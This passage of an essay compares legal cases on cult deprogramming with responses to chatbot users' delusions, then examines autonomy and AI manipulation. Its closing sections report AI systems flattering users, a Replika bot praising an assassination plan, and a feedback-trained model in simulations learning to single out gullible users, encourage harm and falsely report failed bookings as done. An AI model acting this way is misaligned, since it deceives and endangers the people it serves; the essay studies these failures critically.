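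A jury awarded her $1 in compensation from Mills and $1 from the owner of the house, plus $10,000 in punitive damages, for deliberately causing her distress. But it rejected her claim of false imprisonment, and a majority of the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that verdict in *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980). The majority reasoned that The Way had impaired her capacity to consent and that she had regained it after three days of deprogramming, so her later cooperation excused the earlier confinement. Their rule protected parents who reasonably believed that an adult child was in a cult, provided the child "at some juncture assents".

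The verdict is reasonable for the last 13 days, because Peterson had many chances to leave. But under the judges' reasoning, no refusal in the first three days could count as genuine. They dismissed her screams because they thought the group had impaired her will, then gave weight to her good mood because they thought she had recovered it. Yet they gave no weight to her choice to go back to The Way, which she made after the recovery they described. Justice Otis, who dissented, thought a captive might assent merely from exhaustion.

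The majority drew on an article by Richard Delgado, a law professor who wanted the state to be able to enforce deprogramming. Anthony, the psychologist who advised the movements' lawyers, points out that Delgado's argument depended on separating religions that brainwash from those that don't. Nobody had a reliable way to do that. Four years later, in *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), a federal district judge in Minnesota was stricter with deprogrammers. The judge ruled that they had falsely imprisoned William Eilers, rather than leaving that question to the jury. They had abducted him and his pregnant wife outside a clinic.

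### Jason Scott and the end of the Cult Awareness Network

Kathy Tonkin joined the Life Tabernacle Church, a Pentecostal congregation near Seattle, with her six children in 1991. She later left and came to believe it was harming her three eldest sons, who refused to leave with her. A community helpline referred her to Shirley Landa, a volunteer contact for the Cult Awareness Network, who recommended the deprogrammer Rick Ross. Ross persuaded the two younger boys, aged 16 and 13, to leave. Their mother had legal authority over them, but the eldest, Jason Scott, was 18. According to Judge Beezer's opinion in *Scott v. Ross* (1998), Landa warned Tonkin of the legal problems but told her that abducting him was the only way.

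Ross and three helpers held Scott for five days while Ross argued with him about his church. Scott pretended to be convinced, escaped and sued. A criminal jury acquitted Ross of unlawful imprisonment, according to The Seattle Times' *Court Upholds Damages In Kirkland Teen's Anti-Cult Case* (1998). But in September 1995, a federal civil jury awarded Scott $875,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The network was liable for $87,500 of the compensation and $1 million of the punitive damages.

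The Cult Awareness Network filed for bankruptcy. CESNUR's *Another Legal Blow Against the Old Cult Awareness Network (CAN)* describes the buyers of the network's name and telephone number as religious liberty activists who included "some dedicated Scientologists". An appeal court upheld the verdict against the network two to one in April 1998, and the US Supreme Court let it stand in March 1999, as The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999) reported.

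Ross's liability is easy to justify, but the network's is harder. Beezer found enough evidence that its members routinely referred callers to deprogrammers who used force. When the Ninth Circuit refused a rehearing in *Scott v. Ross* (1998), Judge Kozinski dissented for seven judges. He replied that deprogramming a minor with a parent's consent was legal, and that the network had an official policy against the illegal kind. Tonkin had never heard of the network when she rang Landa. Kozinski feared that courts could destroy any campaigning organisation by making it pay for what one volunteer did.

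Scott's side had its own interests, since his lawyer also represented the Church of Scientology, which had long campaigned against the network. After the verdict, Scott told Christianity Today, "What this whole thing has done to my family is just unspeakable." Voice Media Group's *What’s $2.995 Million Between Former Enemies?* describes how he later made peace with his mother, dismissed the lawyer and negotiated a settlement with Ross.

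### Twelve years in Japan and ten days in Spain

In Japan, relatives confined Toru Goto, a member of the Unification Church, from September 1995 until February 2008, with help from a professional deprogrammer and an evangelical pastor. The authorities dropped the criminal case for lack of evidence, according to the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a government advisory body (USCIRF, 2013). Goto then sued, and a Tokyo court ordered his relatives to pay 4.83 million yen. In November 2014 the High Court raised this to 22 million yen, about 150,000 euros at the time.

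*Kidnappers and deprogrammers to pay dozens of million yen* (Fautré, 2014), published on the Church's own website, also lists damages of 11 million yen against the deprogrammer and 4.4 million against the pastor. The Family Federation, as the Church now calls itself, gives the total as 22 million, which suggests that the smaller sums were part of that total. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed the last appeals in September 2015 (FOREF, *Final victory for Mr. Touru Goto*, 2015). Most detailed accounts of Goto's confinement come from his supporters, and at least one Japanese critic of the Church has played it down, but the courts accepted that his relatives had confined him unlawfully.

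In Spain, the police took part in deprogramming. Families in Barcelona complained that a group called CEIS had changed their relatives' personalities and pushed them into prostitution. Officers arrested members in June 1984, and an official warned that they might kill themselves if released. A judge freed them but told the police to hand them to their families and suggest psychiatric care, which was to be voluntary for adults. Officers drove six of them to a hotel, where wooden planks covered the windows and a guard stayed in each room. They could not leave their rooms for the first three days, or the hotel for ten days. They said a psychologist and a psychiatrist deprogrammed them there.

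Spanish courts acquitted the officials because they had meant well. In *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Spain had violated the six people's right to liberty and awarded each of them 250,000 pesetas. The judges added that even a danger of suicide would not have justified "such a major deprivation of liberty". They didn't examine the complaint about religious freedom, so they did not have to decide whether CEIS had controlled anyone's mind.

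### Did it work?

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often deprogramming succeeded, because people who were glad of it had no reason to sue their parents. A former member who testified for the parents in *Katz* said counselling during his own conservatorship had helped him see how the Church deceived people. Accounts like his deserve some weight, although deprogrammers had taught many grateful former members how to explain their past.

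Even an accurate success rate would have meant little without knowing how many members left on their own. By Eileen Barker's figures, roughly six in ten people who joined the Unification Church left within two years. If a deprogrammer had seized 100 new recruits and 65 had left for good, about 60 of them might have left anyway, and the 35 who went back would have had a new reason to distrust their parents. The benefit could have been larger for long-standing members, who were less likely to drift away. Deprogrammers could not tell, because they did not follow similar members whose families had left them alone.

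The theory also made failure hard to notice. Deprogrammers who believed it took a member's arguments as evidence of thorough programming, his agreement as a cure, and his later return to the group as recapture. Nothing a captive did could show them that he had made up his own mind. Agreement was unreliable too, since Scott faked it to get out. Families who reasoned this way had no obvious point at which to stop, which may help explain how a confinement like Goto's could last twelve years.

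Deprogrammers had a financial reason not to examine closely whether someone had been brainwashed. Ross once wrote to an official of the network's predecessor that "a couple of cases right now would be great". A deprogrammer only had to convince a frightened parent. Doctors are also paid to treat the illnesses they diagnose, but they answer to licensing boards, and a colleague can check their diagnosis against published criteria.

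Deprogramming also resembled coercive persuasion more closely than most of the conversions it was supposed to reverse. Like the prisoners Edgar Schein studied, a church member held in a locked motel room could not leave and had nobody nearby who shared his outlook. Molko's hosts had lied to him, but he could leave, and they told him when the next bus left.

Deprogrammers confined people against their will without having established that those people had lost their freedom or that deprogramming usually restored it. Defenders could argue that a few days' confinement is justified by the freedom it restores, much as a surgeon may cut a patient to save his life, but the comparison works only if both of those claims are true.

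### The move to exit counselling

Many critics of the movements gave up force and turned to exit counselling, in which the member is free to leave at any time. A counsellor usually begins by teaching the family about the group and how to stay on speaking terms with the member. If the member agrees to talk, the counsellor, sometimes with a former member, explains what the group has not told its recruits. Giambalvo came to advocate this approach.

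The new name, "exit counselling", did not always mean a complete break with deprogramming. Martin Butz, who answered the Cult Awareness Network's hotline, estimated that he had sent a few hundred callers to exit counsellors. He also gave some callers Ross's number after a television programme had shown Ross restraining a 14-year-old boy. Ross used the term "exit counseling" for the cases he was looking for.

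The best evidence for exit counselling is that it avoids the harm of deprogramming. Deprogrammed people were more distressed, though this may partly reflect whom parents chose to abduct. The family can also try again if a conversation fails. But no controlled trial has shown that counsellors persuade more people to leave than patient relatives would.

Each time exit counselling succeeds, it provides some evidence against the strongest version of the brainwashing theory, which holds that a group destroys its members' power to choose. If that were true, a conversation they were free to leave should seldom change their minds. These successes do fit Benjamin Zablocki's idea that members stay because leaving seems unbearable, since a counsellor can make leaving more bearable by showing members that they would have a family, a home and a future outside the group.

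### What people now do about chatbot users

Nobody is known to have started working as a deprogrammer of chatbot users, and current responses are much milder than deprogramming was. Comparing the two is an inference, but it would be easy to repeat several of the deprogrammers' mistakes.

The simplest response is to cut off access. Parents may take a phone from a 13-year-old, just as Tonkin could legally make decisions for her younger sons. A husband has less justification for changing his wife's passwords, even if he is right about the chatbot. Doing so may also cut her off from friends and doctors when she needs them. Her anger would not prove that the chatbot controls her, since most adults would be angry. He could instead ask her if they can read the conversations together, an option Peterson's parents did not have with The Way's recruiters. If she agrees, they can discuss a particular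 message and whether it is true.

Peer support groups such as the Human Line Project are closer to exit counselling than to deprogramming. People join by choice, can stop attending, and may find it easier to admit an embarrassing belief to someone who once held a similar one. Such a group can still teach its members a single explanation for everything that went wrong. It would learn more about whether it helps by following people for a year and hearing from those who decided the chatbot was not the main problem.

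OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o affected far more people. The company first removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but users protested and it restored the model for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some users had come to regard the model as a friend or partner and grieved its loss.

Withdrawing a model avoids the worst feature of deprogramming, because nobody has to decide that a particular user has lost the power to choose. But when GPT-4o was withdrawn, people it had comforted lost it along with people whose delusions it had encouraged. Users' protests do not prove that their attachment was harmful, since patients also protest when a good doctor retires.

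OpenAI could have measured the effects by withdrawing the model from randomly chosen groups of users at different times, then comparing how the groups slept, felt and spent their days. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how many people the withdrawal protected and how many it hurt.

Companies are also training chatbots to challenge delusions. Experiments have shown that a chatbot can talk people out of conspiracy theories, but believing in a conspiracy is very different from being psychotic, and the same method may not work on delusions. There is little coercion, since the user can close the window. The conflict of interest is more serious, because OpenAI sells the chatbot, decides which conversations look delusional, designs the remedy and reports how well it works. It did ask outside clinicians to judge whether the new replies were suitable, but independent researchers would need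 to follow the users to find out whether they get better.

A chatbot's maker also has to decide which beliefs to challenge, and the judges in *Katz* doubted that anyone could do this fairly with religious ideas. A chatbot that declines to confirm that the neighbours are reading a user's thoughts is only being accurate, but one that tried to argue Micky Small out of her belief in past lives would be doing part of a deprogrammer's job.

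### Treating an illness without a theory of mind control

Involuntary treatment looks most like deprogramming, because doctors may hold people who insist that nothing is wrong, but it can be justified without any theory of mind control. If a man has hardly slept for a week, can't follow a question and plans to step into traffic, a psychiatrist doesn't need to know where he got the idea to justify treating him. The doctors who treated Ms A, the woman who believed she was in touch with her dead brother, could recognise that she was ill without first deciding how much ChatGPT had contributed, and they would have had the same grounds for treating her if she had got the idea from a television programme.

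The court in *Katz* said that if the five members were mentally ill, their parents could still use the ordinary law on psychiatric treatment, with its protections for the patient. Treatment under that law depends on a person's condition and ability to cope, which doctors can examine, rather than on whether the person's beliefs are really their own.

Psychiatrists sometimes treat a patient's denial as a symptom, as deprogrammers did, but denial should never be the main evidence. A doctor also looks for disordered speech, lost sleep, hallucinations and signs of danger, and a healthy person who objects to treatment will usually show none of these. Patients who recover can also say whether the treatment helped, though doctors should interpret their gratitude as cautiously as they interpret objections.

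A psychiatrist's involvement does not protect patients enough on its own. One psychiatrist testified for the parents in *Katz*, and another allegedly took part in the deprogramming at the Spanish hotel. Patients also need recognised criteria, a time limit, and an independent reviewer who can order their release. A woman who believes her chatbot loves her but eats, sleeps and goes to work would not meet the test in *Katz*, even if her family is certain that something has taken her over.

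## What it takes for a person's choice to count as their own

Most people whose families think a church or a chatbot has taken them over are not ill enough for a doctor to treat them against their will. Their choices may still not be fully their own, for instance if someone lied to them or made it very hard to leave. The two camps in the brainwashing debate disagreed about this partly because they had opposite views of the convert's role in conversion.

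### The passive convert and the active convert

Early researchers assumed that something had to be wrong with a person who turned to an unusual religion. Supporters of the brainwashing theory kept that assumption and claimed that a troubled young person could not resist certain techniques. James Richardson, a sociologist who signed the 1987 brief against Margaret Singer's testimony, contrasts this passive convert with an active one in *Conversion*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. Active converts look for meaning, compare what different groups offer, and negotiate over what they will have to do and believe.

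John Lofland and Rodney Stark combined the two pictures in a much-cited 1965 model based on Lofland's research on the early Unification Church. The model covered both the person, including long-standing tension and a habit of seeing problems in religious terms, and the situation, including new friendships inside the group and weakening ties outside it. Later tests gave little support to the more deterministic parts, and Lofland eventually urged researchers to study "how people go about converting themselves". Kilbourne and Richardson (1989), in *Paradigm Conflict, Types of Conversion, and Conversion Theories*, treat how much agency researchers assign to the convert as one of two main divisions in the field.

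The idea that converts are active seekers fits Eileen Barker's figures well, since most workshop guests went home and most recruits left within two years. But seeking doesn't protect anyone from deception. A careful buyer who visits six garages can still buy a car whose mileage has been wound back. David Molko was looking for a better life when two strangers falsely told him that they had no religious connection.

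### Why no expert can testify that someone lost their free will

The American Psychological Association and its co-signers argued that science cannot measure free will. To testify that someone had lost it, a scientist would have to define it, describe how a person's surroundings affect it, and say how strong that effect must be to overcome it. Observation cannot settle this, because a convert whose will had collapsed and one who had changed her mind might attend the same lectures and give the same answers. The signatories concluded that an expert who claimed to tell them apart was offering philosophical speculation.

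The argument that no scientist can testify that a convert lost her free will is a good one, but it also rules out testimony that she kept it. Yet Richardson writes that research has shown recruits to be usually "acting on their own volition". The studies can show that recruits asked questions, compared groups and bargained, which is useful evidence about how they chose but doesn't measure their will.

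The argument also leaves courts free to judge whether a choice was voluntary, as they routinely do without a theory of free will. They ask whether a surgeon explained the risks of an operation, or whether the police kept a suspect awake before he confessed. In a claim of undue influence like Molko's, they ask whether someone abused another person's trust.

In *Wollersheim v. Church of Scientology* (1989), a former member sued over practices that included auditing, Scientology's form of counselling. The California Court of Appeal found enough evidence that the Church had carried out these practices in a coercive environment, so it refused to protect them as voluntary religious practices. Witnesses can describe such an environment, unlike the state of someone's will.

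### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion

The sociologist Robbins, who later signed the 1987 brief, complains in *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law* that talk of mind control mixes two different claims. One is that recruiters lied, which witnesses can prove. The other is that rituals destroyed a convert's free will, which raises all the difficulties above. Robbins thinks mixing them lets people use evidence of lying to support the claim about free will.

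The table separates four kinds of influence. The recruiters' lie comes from Molko's case, and the hint made when a user says goodbye comes from the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. The other examples are invented.

| Influence | How it works | A church | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives people reasons they can weigh | A preacher who names his church argues that prayer makes people kinder | A chatbot sets out accurate evidence for a tax policy |
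| Deception | Gives people false information to reason with | Recruiters tell a guest that they have no religious connection | A companion bot tells a user that a human is typing |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or exploits people's judgement | Members are affectionate to a lonely guest but turn cold whenever she mentions going home | A companion bot hints at one more thing to say when the user says goodbye |
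| Coercion | Uses a threat to make refusal too costly | Leaders threaten to publish a member's confessions if he leaves | A chatbot with access to a user's email threatens to forward private messages |

Coerced people often reason well. As the brief's signatories pointed out, a threat works because its victim makes a rational choice to give up some liberty to avoid the harm. Deceived people can also reason well, though from false premises. It is therefore inaccurate to describe either group as having had their will overridden.

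Manipulation is harder to identify. Tracy Leal, who sued alongside Molko, testified that "large doses of attention and listening and care" had kept her at the farm. Good friends give each other the same things. The members manipulated her if they used their affection to stop her thinking about leaving, but her testimony alone can't establish that they did.

### Three accounts of autonomy

Harry Frankfurt's account of what makes a choice someone's own, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. One drug addict hates his craving and wants not to act on it, while another is glad of his. Both take the drug, but only the first acts on a desire that he rejects. By this standard, staying up until 4 a.m. with a chatbot is less a user's own choice if she wishes she could stop than if she is happy to continue.

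The difficulty is that successful brainwashing would also make its victims happy with their new desires. Frankfurt accepted this, later writing that if people identify with the desires they act on, it doesn't matter how they came to identify with them.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that, roughly, people are responsible for what they do if they can recognise a sensible range of reasons for acting differently and could act on at least some of them. A church member who would give up a fundraising trip if his mother fell ill passes this test, but one who would carry on whatever happened fails it. Observers can partly check this by giving people reasons and watching what they do. But deceived people also respond to reasons, so someone can pass the test and still be badly misled.

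An example in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) makes the history of a desire seem important. Ann is a philosopher who works very long hours because she has come to value doing so. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life until their dean secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Beth now endorses her long hours and responds to reasons just as Ann does, but her devotion to work doesn't seem to be her own in the way Ann's is.

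John Christman had already proposed a test for such cases in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991). A desire passes if the person would not have resisted it had she paid attention to how it was forming, and if she can think about this clearly, without the same influence distorting her answer. One could show a convert the recruiters' plans for his first week and ask whether he minds. This works only if nobody else has shaped his answer, and a deprogrammer can teach him to resent a past he would otherwise have accepted.

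### Beliefs that a user and a chatbot build together

These accounts are easiest to apply when one person has a belief and someone else tries to change it. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) that conversations with chatbots often don't fit this pattern. She draws on a thought experiment about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go. Some philosophers think the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what memory does for other people.

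A chatbot can store and organise a person's thoughts, and it can also reply to them. People normally check their sense of what is real against other people's reactions, and a friendly reply can feel like confirmation even to a user who knows that no person is there. Osler concludes that a user and a chatbot can build a false belief together, each contributing part of it.

Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks talking to Sarai, his companion on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It also called his plan "very wise" and told him he was well trained. Doctors judged that he was psychotic, and a court sentenced him for treason. The delusion and the plan came from Chail, and Sarai's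 replies encouraged him and made him feel that someone shared his mission. Osler speculates that this may help explain why he acted on his delusion, since people with delusions often don't.

In an ordinary conversation, Osler asked Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that she said her mother was hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepted the story and suggested talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer. A chatbot can check the capital of France but usually has to take a user's word about her family. The user therefore plays an active part by supplying the premises, but she isn't fully in charge, since she may mistake her own assumptions for independent confirmation when a confident reply repeats them.

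Osler accepts that readers can learn from the cases even if they reject the theory about notebooks. In Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), she points out that when people share a delusion, each of them at least has their own contact with the world. With a chatbot, the user is always at the centre of the conversation. A church also has its own doctrines and demands, so a new member soon encounters things that do not suit him.

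### Five signs that people can check

The following questions combine what courts look for with the three accounts of autonomy, and they don't come from any single author. People can answer them without deciding whether anyone has free will.

1. Did the person know what they were dealing with? A guest needs to know which church is inviting him. A user needs to know that a chatbot is a program, that it tends to agree with people, and that the company may profit from long conversations.
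2. Could they get contrary information? For a church member, this depends on visits, calls and reading. For a chatbot user, it depends on other people and sources, and on whether the chatbot discouraged her from consulting them.
3. Did they still respond to reasons? Evidence includes the questions they asked, the objections they raised, and whether new facts changed their plans.
4. Could they leave at a tolerable cost? The cost may include money, housing, friends or a companion.
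5. Do they endorse the change later, with full information? Their answer counts for less if someone has coached them.

On the fourth question, Robbins cites a 1979 study by Galanter and colleagues, who asked Unification Church members about the strongest action anyone had taken to discourage them from leaving. Ninety-seven per cent reported nothing worse than disapproval or a little argument. One per cent said that members had limited their movements, for less than an hour. The respondents had stayed, so they may never have tested how hard it was to leave.

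The answers come in degrees, and one bad answer does not make a choice worthless, but it does suggest what would help. Someone who lacks information needs information, and someone who can't afford to leave may need a place to stay, but neither needs medical treatment or confinement.

### A recruit who learns the truth on the twelfth day

Richard Delgado, the law professor who favoured legal deprogramming, argued that a convert never has "full capacity and knowledge simultaneously". In his view, recruits can think clearly at first but don't know who is talking to them, and by the time the group tells them, fatigue, guilt and pressure have left them unable to judge what they hear. Molko's case is a good test of this argument because the record shows what he did before and after he learned who had recruited him.

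Molko did not learn that the group was the Church until the twelfth day. Members told him that people who had heard bad things about the Church tended to be unreceptive if they knew the group's name in advance. This excuse makes the concealment worse, because it shows that they expected the name to affect people's decisions. Molko did decide to stay at the farm during those days, but he misunderstood what he was deciding about.

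After that he knew, and the other signs are mixed. Friends and relatives telephoned to urge him to leave. His parents flew in from Florida for a week but saw him for only a few hours, always with members present, and the group had taught him that his parents were agents of Satan. He still responded to reasons, since he discussed the news with a member he trusted and kept his doubts about the Church's leader. He could leave, though his new friendships would have made it harder. We can learn little from his later rejection of the Church, because it came after three days with deprogrammers.

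Justice Anderson's dissent in Molko's case relied on the legal scholar Shapiro, who held that deceived converts can make a faith their own if they can still evaluate it once they know the truth. The evidence suggests that Molko could, which counts against Delgado. But a fair second decision would have required time away from the people who had lied to him, like the four days Leslie Brown, one of the members in the *Katz* case, took to think before she went back. Molko's decision to stay was probably his own by the end, but the Church still wronged him by lying to get him there.

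### A user who asks for flattery and gets it

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot to praise her novel and never criticise it. She knows she asked for the praise, she can show the manuscript to a friend, and she can stop whenever she likes. If she only wants cheering up after a bad week, she has made her own choice and got what she wanted.

The case changes if she starts to believe the praise. Knowing that it comes from an AI may not protect her, since the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were just as influenced by a flattering reply when they thought an AI had written it. Her request for encouragement didn't cover the conclusion that she should quit her job to write. One way to find out what she really wants is to ask her, on a calm day, whether she would want to be told if the book had no chance of finding a publisher.

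Other users get flattery without realising they have asked for it. Osler gives the example of someone who describes a break-up selectively and gets back a story in which they are the injured party. That person has helped write the story but may take it for an outside opinion, so the answer to the first question is no.

Many users want warmth. After they complained that GPT-5 was less agreeable than its predecessor, OpenAI promised to make it "warmer and friendlier", according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*. People are entitled to prefer a friendly tone, and a chatbot can be friendly about a novel while being accurate about its chances. A request deserves less weight when the person making it is losing the ability to judge the result. Ms A, for example, had hardly slept for two nights when she asked for magical realism.

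### A lonely user whose family disagrees

A widower might talk to a companion bot for two hours every evening and say that it helps him, while his daughter says that it has replaced his family. They are arguing about both whether he chose this freely and whether it is good for him. These are separate questions, because he could have chosen freely and be worse off, or be better off with a habit he can't control.

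He may be right about the benefit. Osler told Nautilus that many people have positive experiences with AI companions, and does not want to stigmatise them. His daughter may also have noticed something he has missed. Relatives who wrote to the Human Line Project reported isolation far more often than users did. But neither her disapproval nor his denial shows that he has lost control.

The widower's behaviour is better evidence. He is responding to reasons if he puts the phone away when his grandchildren visit. It would be more worrying if he turned down invitations he used to enjoy, or became desperate when the service was down for a weekend. If he has repeatedly tried to cut down and failed, his own wish to cut down is a stronger reason to help him than his daughter's opinion. Otherwise she can argue with him and ask him to dinner, but she should not take his phone. Robbins wrote that a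 church member has the right to choose a less beneficial life, and the widower has the same right.

### Vulnerable adults and children

A choice that a person makes while lonely or grieving can still be their own. People often turn to churches and friends at such times, often with good reason. But their loneliness or grief does affect how others should treat them. Under the California law that Mosk applied, conduct may count as outrageous if the person responsible knows that the victim is especially susceptible to mental distress.

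Osler rejects the idea that only a small group is vulnerable. A chatbot will agree with someone who likes to think of herself as kind, even if her friends would not. But Osler also thinks that people who already have delusions, or are predisposed to them, face the greatest danger. Vulnerability can change within days, as it did for Ms A, so a questionnaire at sign-up would miss much of it.

Children need protection even when they seem to know what they are doing. Osler mentions Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI chatbot about "coming home" to it. A boy of that age may know that a chatbot is a program and still be unable to judge what it tells him. Nautilus reports that Osler sees some hope in proposals in California for time limits, usage warnings and age restrictions. Such rules are crude, especially for 17-year-olds, but nobody has to examine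 each child's state of mind to apply them.

An older case also shows why it helps to keep claims about the mind separate from other complaints. Robin George, a girl who joined the Hare Krishnas, and her mother sued the movement for brainwashing Robin and for conspiring to hide her from her parents. A court can decide the second claim without asking whether Robin's faith was her own. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, a jury awarded them $32.5 million, which the judge cut to $9.7 million. The brainwashing claim failed on appeal because Robin had to show that the Krishnas had physically restrained her.

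### Treating adults as puppets, or blaming them for everything

Robbins quotes a prosecutor who described the Hare Krishnas as "an army of zombies or robots". Anyone who sees believers this way has little reason to listen to them, and may feel entitled to confine them for their own good. The same view can also excuse people who should be held responsible. The signatories of the 1987 brief argued that if social pressure meant Molko was not responsible for joining a church, a young man who robbed a bank as his initiation into a street gang could say that he was not responsible for the robbery.

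But the signatories came close to the opposite mistake. In a footnote, they described Molko and Leal as young people searching for meaning who tried a faith until it no longer worked for them, and then "found it convenient to blame the Church". This explanation leaves out the recruiters' lie. It would be a similar mistake to say that a user who steered a chatbot into agreeing with a delusion has only himself to blame.

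Holding one party responsible does not clear the other. A court could hold Chail responsible for taking a crossbow to Windsor Castle, and it would still be worth asking why his companion app produced a reply calling the plan wise.

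## Manipulation by a system that nobody meant to be manipulative

Presumably nobody at Replika wanted its companion to call Jaswant Singh Chail's plan wise. That isn't a complete answer to a charge of manipulation, because "nobody meant it" can describe three very different situations.

Perhaps nobody foresaw the effect. Engineers might give a chatbot a memory so that users don't have to repeat themselves, then find months later that it reminds one man of his delusion every morning. Whether they deserve blame depends on whether they should have tested for this.

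Or the company may have learned of the effect and carried on. A factory owner who discovers that his chimney is making the neighbours ill, and keeps the furnace burning, doesn't want anyone to be ill. But by continuing once he knows, he accepts their illness as a consequence of running the factory.

Training may also have produced a system that selects replies for their effect on the user. Because this is a claim about the system, it can be true whether or not the company knows. It makes the problem harder to fix, though it doesn't make anyone guiltier. Removing a stock phrase is enough if the chatbot flatters people only because it picked up that phrase, but if it flatters them because flattery earns approval, further training will probably turn up another phrase that works as well.

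### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if changing them would raise the reward it receives in training. A diagram of causes makes this easy to check. For a chatbot trained on its users' ratings, the diagram is:

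reply → what the user believes and feels → thumbs-up → reward

The reward depends on how a reply affects the user, so training favours replies that change the user's mind in ways that produce a thumbs-up. This isn't always bad. A program that teaches mathematics also has an incentive to change what its students believe, and it needs that incentive to be useful.

An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because training may be too short or too crude for the system to act on it. A language model can also manipulate without an incentive, by copying manipulative passages from the novels and web pages it learned from.

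Carroll and colleagues say that a system has *intent* if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this neither implies anything about the system's moral status nor excuses its designers. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that ignored it would include accidents, such as a system trying out replies at random during training and happening once on one that was covert, harmful and well rewarded.

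*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A user may know that a chatbot is a program without knowing that the company trained it on ratings, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters. Researchers can't settle this just by asking users, because people tend to say yes when asked whether a system influenced them.

Judging harm means comparing what happened to someone with what would have happened otherwise. People's beliefs change all the time, often for the better, so somebody has to decide which changes are bad, and in politics people will dispute that decision.

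### How training can single out 20 users in 1,000

Suppose 1,000 people each tell a chatbot about a rash plan, and it can either answer candidly or cheer them on. For 980 of them, a candid answer gets a thumbs-up 60 per cent of the time and a cheering one 20 per cent of the time. The other 20 are susceptible to encouragement, and their rates are 30 and 90 per cent respectively.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up from the 980 | Thumbs-up from the 20 | Total |
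|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone candidly | 588 | 6 | 594 |
| Cheers everyone on | 196 | 18 | 214 |
| Cheers on only the susceptible 20 | 588 | 18 | 606 |

The best-rated policy is to treat the 20 differently. The chatbot doesn't need a list of their names, only something in the conversation that tends to give them away. If p is the probability that a user is susceptible, cheering is better rewarded whenever

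0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.3p + 0.6(1 − p),

which works out as p > 0.4.

Suppose 16 of the susceptible users and 20 of the others write something like "you're the only one I can talk to". After that sentence, p is 16/36, or 0.44. Cheering these 36 people on gets about 18 thumbs-up, and candour gets about 17. Because training strengthens whatever got approval, the chatbot will gradually come to stay candid except after that sentence, when it will cheer people on even though more than half of them aren't susceptible.

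No designer in this example wanted anyone to get worse advice. The company would see its approval rate rise from 59.4 to about 59.6 per cent and might reasonably call that an improvement.

### Experiments on training with user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this effect in simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers retrained the model on these ratings over several rounds.

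In one setting, users told the model about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging violence and theft. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the first setting "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else suitable advice. At first the users' background descriptions hinted at which ones were gullible, but the result held without those hints.

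Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by questioning whether the weather suited the trip.

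These experiments show what training does if gameable users exist, but not how many there are, because Williams and colleagues chose the 2 per cent and wrote the instructions that made those users reward bad advice. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's users gave problematic conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is some evidence that real users give such feedback. A company can reduce the danger by using paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about an individual rater. It can learn what pleases raters in general but can't adapt to one person's weaknesses.

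### OpenAI's update of April 2025

In the best-documented real case, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and withdrew it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Its training had included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

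OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' ratings and later called this "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and their account is less flattering to the company. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss that problem. Four employees said that users who tried this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day.

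Even if OpenAI had never trained a model on ratings, its managers were still choosing between versions partly by how often people returned. A version that made people more attached was therefore more likely to be released, whether or not anyone knew why users were returning.

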